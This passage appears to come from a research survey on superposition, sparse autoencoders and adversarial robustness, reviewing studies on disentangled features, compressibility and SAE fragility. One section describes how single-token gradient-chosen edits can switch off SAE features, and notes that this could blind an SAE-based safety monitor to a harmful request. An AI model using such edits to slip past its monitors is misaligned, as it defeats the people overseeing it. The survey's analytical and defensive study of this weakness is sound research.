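The two networks with the highest accuracy under attack both used adversarial training. CAMA didn't. It lost a smaller share of its correct answers than the others, but it classified only a third of the images correctly before the attack. It also has a different architecture from the other three. The correlation uses 12 results from only four networks, so it has much less statistical support than one from 12 independent networks. A more informative test would vary the separation within one architecture and keep the training attacks the same.

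Defences of this kind may work by discarding fragile information rather than by separating features that interfere. In *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao and Mao (2022) separate robust from non-robust features in text. They report better accuracy under attack on text classification and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and conclude that discarding the non-robust features is critical. Ilyas and colleagues' account would predict that discarding these features helps even in a network with no superposition.

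### Small edits that change an SAE's features

The networks above learn disentangled features during training, while an SAE extracts them from an already trained network. An SAE's features can be fragile too. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much a single token can change the features that an SAE finds in a language model. They replaced one token of a short text, or added one at the end, using gradients to find tokens likely to have a large effect. They repeated this for every position and averaged the results.

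They tried to change either the whole set of active features or just one feature. Both kinds of attack could be untargeted, meant to move away from the original features, or targeted, meant to imitate an unrelated text. For the whole set, they measured the share of the most active features that two texts have in common. The table gives the results for Gemma2-9B with an SAE of about 131,000 features.

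| Attack | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, whole set | Lose the original features | Overlap with the original falls from 100% to 20–30% |
| Targeted, whole set | Match an unrelated text | Overlap with that text nearly doubles, from below 30% |
| Untargeted, one feature | Turn off a strong feature or turn on a very weak one | Turning off usually works; turning on consistently fails |
| Targeted, one feature | Copy the feature's state in an unrelated text | Usually works in both directions |

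Apart from the failures in the third row, attacks on single features succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, and about 90 percent of the time when the aim was to turn a feature off. Li and colleagues think the very weak features failed to turn on because many are dead, meaning no input activates them. Attacks made for one model also worked on others, though less well.

Some of these changes may be correct. In one example, "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" became "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views", and only 23.8 percent of the most active features remained. The new headline contains a programming term and no longer names the company, so an accurate list of its concepts should change. Replacing one word in six can change a headline's meaning a great deal, although Li and colleagues assume that small edits change meaning only slightly.

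Their test with synonyms avoids most of this problem. Replacing one word with a synonym, without searching for a harmful one, left an overlap of 66 to 73 percent in the active features across five combinations of model and SAE. It never turned the individual features they tracked on or off. The full list of active features therefore changes even under ordinary rewording, while the tracked features changed only under attack.

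Measuring overlap only by which features are active may exaggerate the instability. Suppose an SAE activates a feature when its reading exceeds 1, and two nearly identical features have readings of 1.02 and 0.98. Lowering the first reading by 0.04 and raising the second by 0.04 replaces one feature with the other, although the activations have barely moved. A measure that accounted for the features' strengths and the similarity of their directions would show a much smaller change.

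Li and colleagues argue that the attacks mislead the SAE without much affecting the language model. They trained linear probes on the model's own activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful. The attacks raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2.5, which shows that the broad properties survived in the activations. The activations may still have changed considerably, because each probe measures only one direction. The attacks were also aimed at the SAE, and an attack aimed at a probe might have succeeded too.

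This is a practical problem for a monitor that relies on SAE features. Someone might be able to turn off the relevant feature with one odd token, while the model still processes the request as harmful. Li and colleagues didn't test a deployed monitor, but they turned off features for clear, named concepts in texts that normally activate them strongly.

### Why an added SAE doesn't protect the network

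Attaching an SAE to a trained network doesn't change how the network computes its output. The network still computes h from the input and the output from h, and the SAE only describes h. Any perturbation that fooled the network before will therefore still fool it.

A defender could replace h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, so that later layers receive only what the dictionary can express. But a good reconstruction has to preserve small differences between inputs, including many that an attacker creates. For a change Δh that leaves the same SAE features active, the reconstruction changes by

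Δĥ = D_A U_A Δh

Here U_A and D_A are the parts of the SAE's two weight matrices for the active features. The reconstruction removes the part of Δh that this product maps to zero and passes on the rest. In the CLIP experiment by Stevinson and colleagues, the rest was nearly always enough to fool the model.

Compression also limits what any SAE can recover. In the earlier example, three equally active features cancel to give h = 0, and no dictionary can recover them from h. Removing the ambiguity would require changing the layers that produce h.

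*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds units for named concepts, such as a beard, to an SAE and trains them with labels and outlines of where each concept appears in an image. On attacked images, the scores for these concepts often became less certain. A detector based on this uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.97 on two datasets and two kinds of network, though detecting an attack doesn't by itself make a network more robust.

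Ding and colleagues retrained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images to make them more robust, though they say explicitly that they aren't proposing a defence. For a ResNet-18 that classifies faces as male or female, retraining every layer raised accuracy under attack from 40 to 81 percent. The robustness came from the retraining, but the concept scores helped show where retraining would be useful, since the layers whose scores changed most under attack generally gained most when retrained alone. The tests used only a single-step attack, which is much weaker than PGD.

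### Robust networks with clearer features

Adversarial training may produce both robustness and disentangled features, so the two could appear together even if disentanglement does not make networks more robust. In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues found that the features of adversarially trained image classifiers are easier for people to interpret than those of ordinary classifiers.

Clearer features don't necessarily overlap less. A network might stop using patterns that people can't see and keep the visible ones, which would make its features easier to recognise regardless of the angles between them. Feature counts are also inconclusive, because adversarial training reduced them in toy models but not in every layer of a ResNet-18.

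### Overlap that makes a network more stable

The case for disentangling assumes that overlap is harmful, but the earlier example of "December" and "Christmas" showed that it can help. Suppose these two words always appear together in the training data. A network can represent both along one dimension, giving each a direction of length 1/√2. The reading for either word is then

(x₁ + x₂)/2

If both words are present with strength 1, both readings are correctly 1. If each input contains independent random noise with standard deviation λ, averaging reduces the noise in the readings to about 0.71λ. An attacker with a budget of ε can change a reading by at most 0.71ε. With a separate dimension for each word, these figures would be λ and ε, so sharing a dimension makes each reading less sensitive to noise and attacks.

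When two words share a dimension, their readings are wrong if only one of them appears. If "December" appears without "Christmas", both get a reading of 0.5, so the network half-detects a "Christmas" that isn't there. With separate dimensions, the readings would be 1 and 0. Distribution shift or an attacker can produce such inputs. Sharing a dimension can therefore improve one kind of robustness and weaken another.

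Prieto and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a linear autoencoder whose data vary along no more dimensions than its layer has, the interference on feature i is

Iᵢ = (1 − Pᵢᵢ) aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the feature's true strength, measured relative to its average, and Pᵢᵢ is the share of the reading that comes from the feature itself, with other features supplying exactly the rest. In the example, Pᵢᵢ is 1/2, so half of each word's reading comes from the other word. Real data fit this condition only approximately, and Prieto and colleagues note that the interference helps less when correlations in new data differ from those in training.

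This arrangement also needs much smaller weights. In the ideal case, the squares of the encoder's weights sum to m, the number of dimensions. If the network instead represents each feature at full length and filters out the interference, the sum is close to the number of features. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sums would be 200 and about 10,000. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it encourages related features to share dimensions.

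Whether a network uses overlap in this way depends on how many dimensions it has. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a ReLU on 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those between months. With fewer than six dimensions, it placed the features in a circle that reflected the correlations. With six to ten, it arranged the features in antipodal pairs and relied on the ReLU to remove interference. With 12, it gave each feature a direction orthogonal to all the others.

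Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar ordering in their toy models. The models kept correlated features orthogonal when they had enough capacity. With less capacity, they placed the features close together so that the interference was positive, and with still less, they merged them into the features' main shared component. Features that seldom appeared together tended to interfere negatively instead. A defence that made all feature directions orthogonal would remove the useful overlaps along with the harmful ones.

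### What separate directions would cost

Giving every feature its own dimension would also require much larger networks. If Llama 3 8B had one dimension for each token in its vocabulary, its layers would be about 31 times as wide, and a weight matrix between two such layers would have nearly 1,000 times as many entries. The model would need still more dimensions for everything else it represents.

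The alternative is to represent fewer features and accept lower accuracy. This is why the network without superposition was less accurate on clean data in the toy experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Robust image classifiers are less accurate too. Yang and colleagues found that every adversarially trained network was at least 8 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one. Giving up useful but fragile patterns in the data would also lower accuracy, so this loss doesn't show that superposition was the problem.

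Developers usually want smaller networks, but shrinking a network can make it easier to attack. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which a few neurons or directions dominate each layer. These networks are compressible because a developer can remove the rest of each layer with little loss of accuracy.

The danger comes from how much the layer stretches its input. The singular values of a weight matrix W are the factors by which it stretches space along different orthogonal directions. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖_F². Suppose a layer has 400 singular values and this sum is 400. If they are all equal, each is 1, and a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the layer's output by 0.1 before any ReLU. If only four are nonzero, and they are equal, each is 10, and an attacker can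 change the output by 1 with a perturbation of the same length.

Barsbey and colleagues prove a more general limit on the largest stretch, ‖W‖₂:

‖W‖₂ ≤ [(1 − ε)/(1 − β)] · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F

In this formula, h is the layer's width, and k is the number of dominant singular values. Here ε is the share of the singular values' sum that lies outside the dominant ones, not an attack budget, and β measures how unequal the dominant ones are. The limit rises as k falls. An upper limit can't show that a compressible network is vulnerable, so the evidence for that comes mainly from their experiments.

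They first trained a small network on handwritten digits and kept ‖W‖_F fixed while making its first layer more compressible. Accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks aligned more closely with the dominant directions and moved the hidden representation further, as the theory predicts. The same drop occurred in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, and in a CLIP model fine-tuned to have fewer dominant neurons.

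Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall, but the more compressible ones were still easier to attack. The weakness also persisted when Barsbey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, then froze its other layers and trained a new final classifier for CIFAR-10. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. Increasing all the weights made networks easier to attack one image at a time, but not more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

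Given these results, a simpler representation isn't necessarily safer. The non-negative features that Zhang and colleagues studied are sparse because each image activates few units. A compressible layer is sparse because the same few neurons or directions dominate for every image. Concentrating a layer's weights in this way makes it amplify its input more, but sparse activations needn't have that effect.

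Stretching can also make a network vulnerable even when its features don't overlap. If a layer has orthogonal feature directions but stretches two of them by a factor of 10, an attacker can move the activations a long way along either one. Stretching in earlier layers could be why wider bottlenecks didn't protect Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers.

Compression can also increase overlap, because the same features must fit into fewer effective dimensions. The experiments by Barsbey and colleagues change compression and overlap together. To separate their effects, a researcher could fix each layer's singular values and vary the number of features it has to represent, then fix the number of features and vary the singular values.
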